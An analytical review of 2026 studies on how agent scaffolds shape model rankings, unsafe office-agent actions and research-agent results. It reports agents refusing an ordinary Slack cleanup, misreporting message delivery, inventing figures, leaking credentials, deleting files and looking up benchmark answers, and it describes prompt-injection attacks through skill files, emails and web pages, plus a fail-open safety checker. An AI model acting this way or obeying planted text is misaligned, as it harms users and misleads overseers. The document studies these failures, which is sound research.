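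Gundlach and colleagues compared model rankings between pairs of HAL scaffolds using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. On GAIA, τ between the generalist scaffold and a research scaffold was only 0.17, so about 58% of pairs of models kept their order. DeepSeek V3 and o3 ranked far better in the generalist scaffold. On SciCode, the order mostly held. Hardy and colleagues also found low agreement on GAIA and high agreement on SciCode, which is expected because both analyses use the same leaderboard.

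The analyses seem to conflict on CORE-Bench Hard. Hardy and colleagues estimate the highest agreement there, but Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation between the rankings in CORE-Agent and Claude Code. The choice of models probably explains the difference. Gundlach and colleagues describe the Claude Code results as coming from Claude models, which are fewer and closer in ability than the 34 models in the full CORE-Bench data. A developer choosing between a strong model and a weak one can therefore partly trust a ranking from another agent scaffold. Such a ranking is much less reliable for choosing between two neighbours on the leaderboard. In many cases, Hardy and colleagues put the probability that one neighbour is better than the other near one half.

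A joint analysis of all nine benchmarks gives some idea of where the disagreements come from. The variance between models is about 0.61. Particular models suiting particular scaffolds across all benchmarks adds only 0.13, but combinations that do well or badly on one particular benchmark add a further 0.30. Scaffolds also change which tasks get solved. After accounting for average differences, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. Two scaffolds with the same overall score may therefore succeed on different tasks, which matters to a user whose work resembles only a few of them.

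### Evidence from several benchmarks

A lead across several kinds of work supports a claim about the model better than a lead on a single long benchmark. Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise model reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for roughly $8,100, while the full set of runs cost more than $47,000. A smaller analysis of the Harbor Index, which draws tasks from 29 benchmarks, some of them also on HAL, showed a similar pattern.

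They also tested whether their estimates of model ability predict results on four outside benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the full SWE-bench Verified. The average Kendall's τ was 0.789, compared with 0.463 for a simple average of HAL scores. The statistical adjustment seems to recover something that carries over, which is encouraging for model-level claims. But each comparison involved only six to 20 models, and the interval for the improvement on each outside benchmark includes zero. The outside benchmarks also test agents or tool use, so predicting them well doesn't show that the estimates apply to bare models.

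### Rankings can hold while scores change

A developer who has already chosen a model usually wants to know how often it will succeed, and even a correct ranking doesn't show that. On ScienceAgentBench, Gundlach and colleagues found that a scaffold with a self-debugging loop made models more accurate and cheaper to run than the generalist scaffold did. A uniform improvement like this leaves the ranking intact, but the success rates measured with the generalist scaffold no longer apply.

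Generalizability theory has a separate coefficient for scores, called *absolute reliability*. Its denominator includes the effects that cancel out of a ranking, with V_T for differences in difficulty between tasks:

R_absolute = V_M / (V_M + (V_T + V_MT)/t + (V_S + V_MS)/s + (V_ST + V_e)/(t × s))

In the invented example, with V_T = 5, the coefficient for absolute scores is 0.53 with one scaffold and 100 tasks, compared with 0.65 for the ranking. Most of the loss comes from V_S, the scaffold's average effect, which more tasks can't reduce. Hardy and colleagues calculated this coefficient from raw pass rates instead of log-odds and found it lower on all nine benchmarks and near zero on several. They conclude that the HAL data don't support reliable absolute scores. An agent's success rate is therefore even weaker evidence than its rank about results with another scaffold.

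### Three other ways of dividing the credit

Gundlach and colleagues also asked whether models or scaffolds explain more of the differences in HAL scores at a given price. Their initial regression predicted a score (as log-odds) from the benchmark and the cost of the run. Its adjusted R² was 0.519, meaning that it explained about 52% of the variance after a penalty for extra variables. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the most extreme cases, switching from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. They describe the work as a first pass, for which Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their guidance.

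The regression holds cost constant, so it measures value for money more than ability. A scaffold that raises accuracy by using far more tokens gets little credit. Most HAL scaffolds are also specific to a single benchmark, and may suit that benchmark without being better elsewhere. For example, Gundlach and colleagues found exceptionally high results for Claude Code on CORE-Bench, but in METR's tests on its own tasks, Claude Code had no clear advantage over a simple loop.

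*How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, concludes that picking the best harness improves results about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. The first comparison is between the best available options, so adding one excellent harness or model to the leaderboard could change which choice matters more.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, reached a result that is more favourable to model-level claims. They used item response theory, which test designers use to estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions together. In their version, the log-odds that a system solves a task are

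model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty

The formula has no interaction term, so it treats a better scaffold as helping every model by the same amount and never changing their order. Ge and colleagues tested it on combinations of model and scaffold that were left out of the fitting data, although each model and each scaffold appeared there separately. When they compared a success with a failure from SWE-bench Verified, the formula gave the success the higher probability about 93% of the time. A baseline that used only each task's average success rate scored 85%, and a similar statistical model fitted to all the data, including the test cases, scored 95%. Simply adding the effects of model and scaffold therefore loses little accuracy in predicting results over a wide range of models and tasks.

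They also estimated the models' abilities on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in two ways, once from runs in a single scaffold, Terminus 2, and once from runs in all scaffolds. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.974. Ge and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require model ability to be separable from the scaffold. The average model had run in only about three scaffolds, one of which was Terminus 2, so the two estimates share much of their data and the formula had few chances to fail. A better test would leave the Terminus 2 runs out of the second estimate. Of the 72 scaffolds in their combined data from four benchmarks, 46 appeared only once, so Ge and colleagues consider the scores of many scaffolds poorly calibrated. They also warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train more models alongside particular scaffolds.

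The high correlation is compatible with HAL's low reliabilities. Across their four benchmarks, Ge and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and differences in ability that large easily outweigh an interaction between model and scaffold. HAL's models are closer in ability. The pooled HAL analysis also found little general tendency for particular models to suit particular scaffolds, which is roughly what the additive formula assumes.

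### Why the shares of variance are not comparable

Such results don't give comparable percentages for how much of performance comes from the scaffold. The researchers divide up different quantities, so their percentages would differ even if they were all studying the same facts.

In one set of fits by Hardy and colleagues, models account for about 3% of the variance in single pass-or-fail results and scaffolds for about 2%. Most of the variance comes from tasks (33%), benchmarks (26%) and the residual (24%). Averaging over many tasks before calculating the shares, as Zhang and colleagues did when comparing harness and model variance, removes most of the residual and increases the shares of models and scaffolds. A factor that accounts for a small share of the variance in single results can still have a large effect. In the pooled analysis, the estimated standard deviation between models is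 0.78 on the log-odds scale. If one model has an even chance on a task, a model two standard deviations better has a chance of about 83%.

The estimates also depend on the method used, even when the data don't change. Hardy and colleagues tried five methods. Model–task interactions account for 1% to 11% of the variance under their Bayesian model, depending on the benchmark, but 40% to 57% under a method based on distances between results, which has no separate term for the residual.

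Finally, any share depends on which models and scaffolds are in the sample, as Zhang and colleagues' ratio of variances does. Even within one analysis, the comparison can be too uncertain to use. Hardy and colleagues found a probability of about 50% that average effects vary more across models than across scaffolds, because only two scaffolds appear on more than one benchmark.

### No scaffold is not one more scaffold

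All these estimates concern changes from one agent scaffold to another. A reliability of 0.85 means that a ranking would probably hold in another scaffold of the kind sampled. A bare model isn't a scaffold of that kind, so we can't infer from this figure whether the ranking would hold there. Hardy and colleagues say that their data don't support generalising to unrelated scaffolds, or causal claims about replacing one scaffold with another.

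Removing a scaffold can also reorder models in ways that swapping scaffolds can't. One AssistantBench task asks which gyms near a park in New York offer classes before seven in the morning. Bare models can't look this up, so most would fail, and their ranking would depend on guesses and memorized facts. A USACO problem is self-contained, so a bare model could at least write a solution. The ranking might well survive on USACO, but HAL can't show this either. Some successes also depend on access that a bare model lacks. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task.

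A few entries come closer to a bare model. The lowest-rated scaffold in Ge and colleagues' analysis is "RAG", or retrieval-augmented generation, which in its simplest form looks up relevant text, adds it to the prompt and calls the model once. Its score is 2.25 below that of SWE-agent. If the two scores were equally well calibrated, a model with a 50% chance of solving a task in SWE-agent would have about a 10% chance with RAG. However, the estimate probably rests on early models, and the additive formula assumes that every model would lose the same amount.

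One of HAL's three SciCode scaffolds is labeled "scicode_zero", which suggests a plain prompt without examples. Hardy and colleagues treat it as one more draw from the population of scaffolds and don't compare it with the rest. SciCode would suit such a comparison, since earlier researchers had tested most of Kapoor and colleagues' models on it as plain language models without tools. But every HAL score on SciCode is below 10%, so the comparison would need stronger models or easier problems to show much about which rankings survive.

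## Office agents: unsafe actions that depend on tools and instructions

The HAL benchmarks measure whether an agent completes its task. An office agent with access to email and files can also do harm, such as sending a confidential contract to the wrong person or emptying a mailbox. Two studies from April 2026 measured how often agents do this kind of harm in simulated workplaces. In both, the rates depended on the instructions and software around the model. A report that an agent deleted a user's files is therefore not straightforward to apply to a chat product built on the same model.

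### Simulated offices with and without guidance

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in working imitations of Gmail, Slack, and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. Each imitation stores its data in a database and accepts the same kinds of requests as the real service. The agent works through a command line. After each task, a program compares the databases with a copy saved beforehand, so the score depends on what the agent changed rather than what it reported.

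Twenty of the 44 tasks are ordinary office work, and a run succeeds if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. The other 24 are safety tasks, in which a careless agent could leak confidential data, delete protected emails or give outsiders access to files. Scores on the safety tasks run from −1 to 1. An agent that does nothing scores 0, and one that takes a harmful action can score below 0. The *unsafe action rate* is the share of safety runs with a negative score, and the *safe completion rate* is the share that score at least 0.8.

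The experiment varied two kinds of guidance. *Domain skills* are files that explain the commands for each service, which the agent opens when it needs them. The *meta prompt* is a set of ten rules added to the agent's instructions. Five are about safety, such as treating text inside emails as data rather than instructions, and five are about getting the work done, such as processing every item. The agent has neither kind of guidance in the "off/off" condition and both in the "on/on" condition. The off/off agent isn't told how to reach the office services, but it is still far from a bare model because it has a command line and a control loop.

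These are the results in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that works with models from different companies:

| Model | Task success: off/off | Task success: on/on | Unsafe actions: off/off | Unsafe actions: on/on | Safe completion: on/on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 63% | 0% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 3% | 60% | 0% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 58% | 4% | 10% | 48% |
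| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 56% | 0% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 53% | 0% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% | 39% | 0% | 23% | 26% |

With guidance, every model did far more work and also more harm. The differences between models are less certain. Even the gap between GPT-5.4's unsafe action rate of 7% and the 23% of three other models was not significant after Li and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. The safety tasks were meant to provoke violations, so these rates don't estimate how often agents act unsafely in everyday office work.

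### The information floor

Li and colleagues attribute the zeros in the off/off column to an *information floor*, meaning that the agents did so little harm because they lacked the information they needed to act. On this explanation, the zeros are not evidence that the models are safe until someone adds instructions. Across the 11 combinations of model and scaffold, between 39% and 65% of off/off runs ended within three steps without productive action. With full guidance, that fell to between 0.5% and 7%. In one run, Flash-Lite made a single empty tool call and then replied that it had no access to the user's email, although the tools were there. The safe completion rates also fit this explanation. In OpenClaw, no model safely completed more than 2% of the safety tasks without guidance, whereas an agent that avoided harm through good judgement would still finish some of them.

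GPT-5.4 in Codex is a useful check because it often found the tools without help. At off/off, it succeeded on 30% of ordinary tasks and its unsafe action rate was 10%. With full guidance, the unsafe rate was still 10%, but safe completions rose from 18% to 50%. Among runs that ended in either an unsafe action or a safe completion, the unsafe share fell from about a third to a sixth. This is only one combination of model and scaffold, with wide margins of error, but guidance seems to have made the agent more useful without making it more dangerous.

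Inactivity can have other causes. Without any safety rules, Opus 4.6 refused to remove inactive members from a Slack channel because people on leave shouldn't be penalised. GPT-5.4's low unsafe action rate in OpenClaw partly reflects 39 runs that it abandoned after the simulated services displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled". In Codex, the same model continued after the same warning. An unsafe action rate is therefore hard to interpret without the safe completion rate.

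It is also hard to say how much the safety rules helped, because no condition tested them alone. They were part of a meta prompt that also names the commands that reach the office services, which may be why the meta prompt on its own raised Sonnet 4.6's task success in OpenClaw from 0% to 58%. Adding the meta prompt to skills lowered Sonnet's unsafe action rate from 21% to 13% in Claude Code but raised it from 9% to 13% in OpenClaw. The rules backfired in one run, where a legal document said that nobody should amend the contracts until the clients had been notified. Sonnet noticed this, decided that it was the kind of embedded instruction the rules told it to ignore, and changed all five contracts.

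### One client's permission design

Flash-Lite ran in both OpenClaw and Google's own Gemini CLI under all four combinations of guidance:

| Guidance | Unsafe actions: Gemini CLI | Unsafe actions: OpenClaw | Task success: Gemini CLI | Task success: OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Meta prompt only | 13% | 17% | 27% | 26% |
| Skills only | 48% | 18% | 26% | 22% |
| Both | 33% | 23% | 41% | 39% |

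With skills only, the agent took unsafe actions more than twice as often in Gemini CLI as in OpenClaw, although it completed about as many ordinary tasks in both. Li and colleagues read the source code of both programs and traced the difference to permissions. By default, OpenClaw blocks all but six commands, and any approval for an exception expires after 30 minutes. Gemini CLI relies more on a language model to judge whether an action is safe, and its design is "fail-open", meaning that the action goes ahead if that checker is switched off or fails to start.

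The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by changing only the permissions. Gemini CLI had the same permission design in every row of the table, yet with the meta prompt only it had the slightly lower unsafe action rate. Permissions can therefore be at most part of the explanation, perhaps in combination with what the skill files encouraged the agent to try. Many of the harmful actions also used the same commands as legitimate work, and a list of permitted commands doesn't limit which folders those commands are used on. In one task, Flash-Lite in Gemini CLI shared an entire folder of client contracts with outsiders on all ten runs with skills, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same in OpenClaw. Testing a version of Gemini CLI that blocked actions whenever its checker failed would show how much the permission design matters.

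With full guidance, Claude Code and Codex were within 3 points of OpenClaw, so the gap isn't a general feature of scaffolds that developers build for their own models.

### Planted instructions in three scaffolds

Most of the ClawsBench safety tasks test an agent's judgement about ordinary material. The other study, *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text for an agent to read and act on. Its 120 cases are set in five kinds of workplace, including a finance department and a clinic. The user asks only for harmless work, over as many as 64 turns. The hostile text is in a skill file, an email that seems to come from a colleague, or a web page. An attack succeeds if the agent fully completes the intended harmful action, such as putting planted values into a draft email or overwriting a trusted file.

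| Model and scaffold | Skill file | Email | Web page | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 55.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenClaw | 72.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw | 77.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek V3, OpenClaw | 82.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | 90.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Nanobot | 50.0% | 62.5% | 33.3% | 48.6% |
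| Claude Sonnet 4.6, NemoClaw | 58.3% | 58.3% | 20.8% | 45.8% |

In OpenClaw, all five models were most vulnerable to skill files and least vulnerable to web pages. Wei and colleagues attribute this to trust, since agents treat skill files as operating procedures but check web content against local files. For Sonnet in Nanobot, email was the most dangerous channel. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw with restrictions on network and file access, had a slightly higher overall rate than OpenClaw. One possible reason is that such restrictions don't stop an agent from writing a planted value into a draft.

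The models differed by up to 35 points in one scaffold, while Sonnet's results differed by at most 8.6 points across three. Only Sonnet ran in all three, so this doesn't show that scaffolds matter less than models in general. The scaffolds may also have been tested on different cases or scored differently. Wei and colleagues say that they scored each case by the majority of three runs. With 40 cases per channel, every rate should then be a multiple of 2.5%, but 33.3%, 58.3% and 20.8% are not. Those rates would fit 24 cases per channel, or a count of individual runs. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and 8.6 points is only about ten cases in 120.

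All five models now have successors, so their rates apply to early 2026 at best. The pattern by type of harm may last longer. Sonnet never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action such as deleting files, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of cases. There were only 15 cases of each type, so Sonnet's true rate for either could still be almost one in five, but the difference from GPT-5.1 is too large to attribute to chance.

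### Readiness, input and permission

For an agent to delete a user's files, three things have to come together. I will call them readiness, input and permission.

*Readiness* is the model's part in the unsafe action. Given what it has read, the model issues the command to delete instead of refusing or asking, whether from poor judgement or willingness. The five-model comparison isolates readiness fairly well, because GPT-5.1 carried out destructive actions and Sonnet didn't, with the same scaffold and cases.

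*Input* is everything that prompts the action, including the user's request, the system prompt, skill files and any planted text. In eight cases, Wei and colleagues changed only the input, replacing coworkers' names in the workspace with job titles. Sonnet had put all 40 planted secrets into its output before the change, and it put in 19 afterward.

*Permission* is the combination of tools and access rights that turns the model's text into a deletion. Neither study varied it alone.

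A chat wrapper without file access can't delete files itself. The model's readiness to delete them can still carry over as unsafe advice. For example, if a user asks how to free up disk space, the model might suggest a command that deletes too much. The command would run with the user's permission, though the user has a chance to notice the mistake first. Planted text can reach the model only if the user or the wrapper provides it, for example in a pasted email or a retrieved web page.

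Harm caused by a model's text can be just as great without tools, because a chat user can still rely on an invented figure or a false report. In the invoicing example, a forged email might give a new bank account for payments. If the owner pastes it into a chat and asks for reminders, the model may copy the account number into every draft. Several failures in these studies were of this kind. In one of Wei and colleagues' cases, Sonnet reported a planted false statement as a genuine finding, although it had resisted planted commands in similar cases. In ClawsBench, Flash-Lite invented financial figures, giving $278,000 where the true amount was $3.2 million. Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 reported that they had delivered messages to people when they had actually sent them to Slack's own bot.

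Neither study measured how often such things happen in chat. Short conversations may reduce the risk from planted text. On eight finance cases, Wei and colleagues found that attacks on Sonnet succeeded 77.5% of the time in 64-turn conversations and 50.0% of the time in 10-turn conversations. But 50% is still high, and even the short runs used an agent scaffold.

The same separation matters when an agent looks safe. If a scaffold blocks every attempt to delete files, its record will contain no deletions, no matter how often the model tries. A developer who then puts the model in a thin wrapper with an unrestricted command line removes that protection, so a simpler scaffold can be more dangerous for this kind of risk.

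### From chat answers to agents

People also reason in the opposite direction, from a model's good answers in chat to the safety of agents built on it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young criticise this inference in the case of questionnaire-style tests, which describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. An item from the TrustLLM benchmark, for example, casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep it safe and entertained. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

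1. Researchers use such answers to judge broad tendencies, such as how safe a model is.
2. A judgement that broad has to cover the ways people deploy the model, including as an agent.
3. The answers therefore support it only if they generalise to the model's behaviour inside relevant scaffolds. This assumption is *Scaffold-generalization*.
4. Agents differ from bare models in their inputs, outputs, continued interaction and internal processing, and these differences change behaviour.
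5. Nobody has given good evidence that the answers predict an agent's behaviour in spite of this.
6. So the answers are not adequate evidence that an agent is safe.

Because of its first two premises, the argument doesn't apply to someone who uses a questionnaire only to learn whether a model can predict people's moral judgements or how the model behaves in chat.

The most direct evidence for premise 4 is that some models refuse a request in chat but carry it out as agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report a 2024 finding by Andriushchenko and colleagues that models which usually refused harmful requests often complied inside an agent scaffold, without any special prompt to defeat their safety training. Kumar and colleagues found much the same for agents that operate a web browser. Developers have since replaced those models, so the results show that the gap existed but not how large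 it is today.

Later work suggests that the problem persisted in newer models. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) applied standard training from human feedback to a misaligned model, which then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest that such results occur because safety training mostly rewards good replies to short prompts, so it may not shape what a model does over many steps with tools. Wei and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Cartagena and Teixeira in which a model could refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls.

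ClawSafety provides weaker evidence on this question than its conclusion implies. Wei and colleagues contrast models that refuse harmful requests in chat with attack success rates of 40% to 75%, but they report no chat runs. The two cases also differ in input as well as scaffold, because a harmful request is open and an injection is hidden. A chat model might well follow text planted in a pasted document too. A fair test would give the same model the same request, or the same planted text, with and without the scaffold.

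Premise 5 depends on whether there is good reason to expect a model's chat answers to predict its behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider two possible reasons. The first is that a model might react to a description just as it would to the real situation, but models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and small changes in wording can alter their answers. The second is that a model might be able to predict its own behaviour. However, its training data contain little about how it acts as an agent, and the successes in self-prediction that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite involve simple tasks, such as naming the second character of its own output.

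Some of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's supporting points are weaker. They argue that if chat answers revealed the effects of scaffolds, developers would have little incentive to build scaffolds. But developers build them mainly to make models more capable, which needn't change how a model behaves when it has a chance to do harm. The evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because most of it shows that models do more harm as agents than in chat. A questionnaire could still be informative if the models with the best answers also made the safest agents, even if every model did more harm with tools. They themselves compare the problem to a personality questionnaire, which is valid if its scores correlate with behaviour. Testing for that correlation would require questionnaire scores and measurements of agent behaviour for many models, which the studies they describe don't provide.

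They concede that the question is still open. One test they propose is to give the questionnaire to models trained to have a known dangerous tendency. The questionnaire would be useless for that tendency if it failed to pick out these models, but would deserve some trust if it identified them across many scaffolds. They also accept that a well-designed questionnaire may validly test narrow risks in chat. It may therefore be a better guide than an agent benchmark for a chat wrapper without tools, if its short descriptions resemble what users type.

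## Research agents: the system's results and the model's ability

When an agent identifies an unknown compound or solves a research problem in mathematics, people tend to credit its model with the skill, and often assume the model used the method a scientist would. Two papers from spring 2026 seem to disagree about how much the scaffold contributes to such results. In one, the scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the variation the researchers could explain. In the other, a large scaffold raised the score on a set of very hard mathematical problems from 19% to 48%.

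### Three models and two scaffolds in eight sciences

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) introduces Corral, a test framework that varies the model and the scaffold independently on the same tasks. The tasks come from eight scientific domains. Some, such as molecular simulation, mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure correctly, while others require it to discover something hidden. One environment simulates a classic introductory chemistry exercise, in which the agent identifies the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents, running flame tests and watching for precipitates. Every test uses up some of a limited sample. The easiest version has three to five candidate ions, and the hardest has 15 or more.

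GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B attempted the tasks in two scaffolds, over more than 25,000 runs. One scaffold, ReAct, put reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text, and the other used a structured tool-calling interface. The best combinations of model and scaffold scored close to full marks on the guided procedural tasks, but none reached 60% on the hardest versions of ion identification and of working out a molecule's structure from its spectra.

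In nearly every domain, scores varied more between models than between scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues also asked each model separate questions about the knowledge and reasoning each domain requires, and used the answers to predict its success as an agent. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that their statistical model explained, the domain and version of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that the model determines how well the agent performs.

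This suggests that someone who runs one of these models in a simple loop would see little change from switching to another simple loop. It also suggests that short questions can help predict an agent's capability, although three models are too few to establish this.

However, the 1.5% doesn't measure what a scaffold adds to a bare model. Ríos-García and colleagues count the tools as part of the environment, so every run had them, whereas a bare model couldn't add a reagent. The researchers also deliberately kept both scaffolds minimal, without planners, teams of agents or other elaborate software. As with the variance ratios for coding agents, the shares depend on the choice of models and scaffolds.

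Some of the differences between models may be easy to remove with software. GPT-OSS-120B sent malformed replies, such as tool requests in an invalid format, in 41% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Sonnet 4.5. The scaffolds did not try to repair them. A loop that asked for a corrected reply might have raised GPT-OSS's scores and narrowed the gap.

### Evidence that agents collect and don't use

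Ríos-García and colleagues also studied how the agents reached their answers. They had Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of ReAct runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and link the steps that depended on one another. On a check of 25 runs, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time. The researchers then counted the runs in which certain patterns appeared:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
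|---|---|
| The agent never revises a belief | 71% |
| It gathers a result and continues without using it | 68% |
| It states a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| It revises a belief after contrary evidence | 26% |
| It tests one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

In one run, Sonnet 4.5 retrieved a list of 20 candidate structures that included the right one, then guessed structures one by one without consulting the list. In another, it simulated the spectrum of its favoured compound and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote that the answer must be a different compound, but submitted its favoured one anyway.

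A run counts toward the 68% if the agent left even one result unused, so the figure is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. An unused result also isn't always a mistake, because an agent following a known procedure can safely ignore output it doesn't need. The rate was highest, at 82%, in the procedural domains, where the agents did best.

The same figures suggest that many successful runs contained unused evidence, which a score based on the final answer would not reveal. An agent that names the right ions in a sample may have chosen a reagent that distinguishes the remaining candidates and revised its view after the result. Or it may have recognised a familiar combination of colours, or guessed from a short list. All three earn full marks, but only the first is likely to work on an unfamiliar sample with 15 candidates. A correct output is therefore evidence that the agent could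 produce that output, but much weaker evidence that the model has a particular method.

Repeating a task gives some evidence about the method, because a sound method should usually work again. In the spectroscopy and ion tasks, the probability of succeeding on every one of four to six trials was below 5%. Another approach, used in a test described in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), is to score each run once on the final state and once on how the agent got there. For example, an agent may repeat a request that appeared to fail without checking whether the first attempt went through. If it didn't, the repeat does no harm and the run passes on its final state, but the same behavior could cause a duplicate next time.

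Written reasoning is imperfect evidence too, because a model may use a result without mentioning it. The findings also don't transfer directly to a bare model, which gathers no evidence. If a chemist pastes a spectrum into a prompt and asks for the compound, the related risk, which the Corral runs didn't test, is that the model overlooks part of the data.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that scaffold engineering alone can't fix these habits. Their main evidence is an experiment that started agents partway through earlier successful runs. On procedural tasks, one or two steps from those runs were enough to improve the results, but on hypothesis-driven tasks, only nearly complete runs helped. The experiment shows that a good start doesn't make the agent reason well afterwards, but it doesn't test a scaffold that checks the reasoning and rejects bad answers. Google's AI co-mathematician includes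 such checks.

### The AI co-mathematician and its base model

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace in which a mathematician works with agents built on Google's standard Gemini models. A coordinator agrees on the question with the user and divides the work into parallel workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can search the literature, have another agent write code, or ask Gemini Deep Think, a Gemini system for extended reasoning, to attempt a proof. The agents share files and keep a record of failed approaches. The scaffold determines when work is finished by requiring code to pass its tests and every AI reviewer to approve a report.

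Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the system on Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch entered the 48 private problems itself, so the developers never saw them. For this test, the system had to work without human help and give one final answer. Epoch obtained the base model's score using its own scaffold and describes the scaffold's rules in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

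| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | AI co-mathematician |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Deep Think available for proofs |
| Tools | Python, with no memory between calls | Literature search, code libraries, shared files |
| Organisation | One loop | Parallel workstreams with reviewers |
| Limit per problem | 1,000,000 tokens, with a forced answer from 660,000 | 48 hours, no limit on tokens or model calls |
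| Problems solved | 19% (about 9 of 48) | 48% (23 of 48) |

The difference of about 14 problems is too large to attribute to chance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that parallel branches, enforced review and their tools improve results. The comparison shows only that the whole system did better, because the tools, organisation, available models and computing budget all changed together. They acknowledge that their system probably cost more to run, but describe the computation only as broadly comparable to a long software engineering session with an AI assistant. It's therefore impossible to say what the base model would have scored with the same resources.

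Even the 19% isn't a bare-model score, because Gemini 3.1 Pro could run Python and continue for up to a million tokens. On 100 internal problems, Zheng and colleagues did compare their system with single calls to Gemini 3.1 Pro and to Deep Think. The system clearly beat both, but it again used more computation.

The accounts of individual problems give better evidence of what the scaffold contributed. In a tiling problem, the system reduced the question to a form that a standard logic solver could handle and developed the code over many steps, while the single models attempted a much harder theoretical solution. In a representation theory problem, the system looked up the exact statement of a theorem, while the single models tried to apply more general theorems whose conditions didn't fit. In both cases, the scaffold supplied resources that a user of a bare model would have to provide. Someone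 who pasted the theorem into a prompt might recover part of the gain.

A mathematician's help can matter as much as the software. Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory and received a proof that one of the system's reviewers had marked as flawed. He saw that the strategy was clever and that he could fill the gap. The system then wrote a complete proof, which he generalised. The model alone should not get credit for the solution, because the reviewer and Lackenby both contributed.

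These scores don't show the current limit of AI in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% for that model on the corrected Tier 4 set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 revision corrected 12 problems and removed seven, so this score isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The co-mathematician still shows how hard it is to divide credit between a model and its scaffold.

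### What five attempts are worth

A large scaffold often buys more attempts at a problem. This makes a budget difference easy to mistake for a better design. Suppose that a bare model solves a certain problem 20% of the time. Five independent attempts all fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.67

With a perfect checker to pick out a correct answer, the system succeeds 67% of the time, although each attempt is no better than before. Without a checker, the user has five answers and doesn't know which, if any, is right. Choosing one at random brings the success rate back to 20%. Other ways of choosing give different results:

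| How the system chooses among five attempts | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 67% |
| First answer accepted by a checker that passes all correct answers and a quarter of wrong ones | 46% |
| Most common answer, if all wrong answers differ | 34% |
| Random choice | 20% |
| Most common answer, if all wrong answers are the same | 6% |

Voting helps when the model's mistakes vary, but hurts when the model tends to repeat the same one. The imperfect checker more than doubles the success rate, but half of the answers it accepts are wrong. A user who sees only that an answer passed the check could easily trust it too much.

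The co-mathematician's reviewers are imperfect checkers of this kind. Zheng and colleagues report that when an agent can't fix a flawed argument, repeated revision sometimes leaves the argument flawed but stops the reviewer from detecting the error, though they say this is relatively rare. The system had no answer key during Epoch's test, so extra attempts alone can't explain its score. It also needed some way to choose or improve its answers, which the reviewers may have provided. Longer reasoning within a single attempt could also have helped.

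The 67% also depends on the attempts being independent and the model having a 20% chance of solving the problem. A benchmark score of 20% doesn't establish this, because the model might always solve the same fifth of the problems and never solve the others, in which case repeated attempts would add nothing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a case between these extremes. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems in the ChatGPT web app and six in Epoch's scaffold, but only eight different problems in total. If every problem had offered the same independent chance, the two runs should have solved about 11 different problems.

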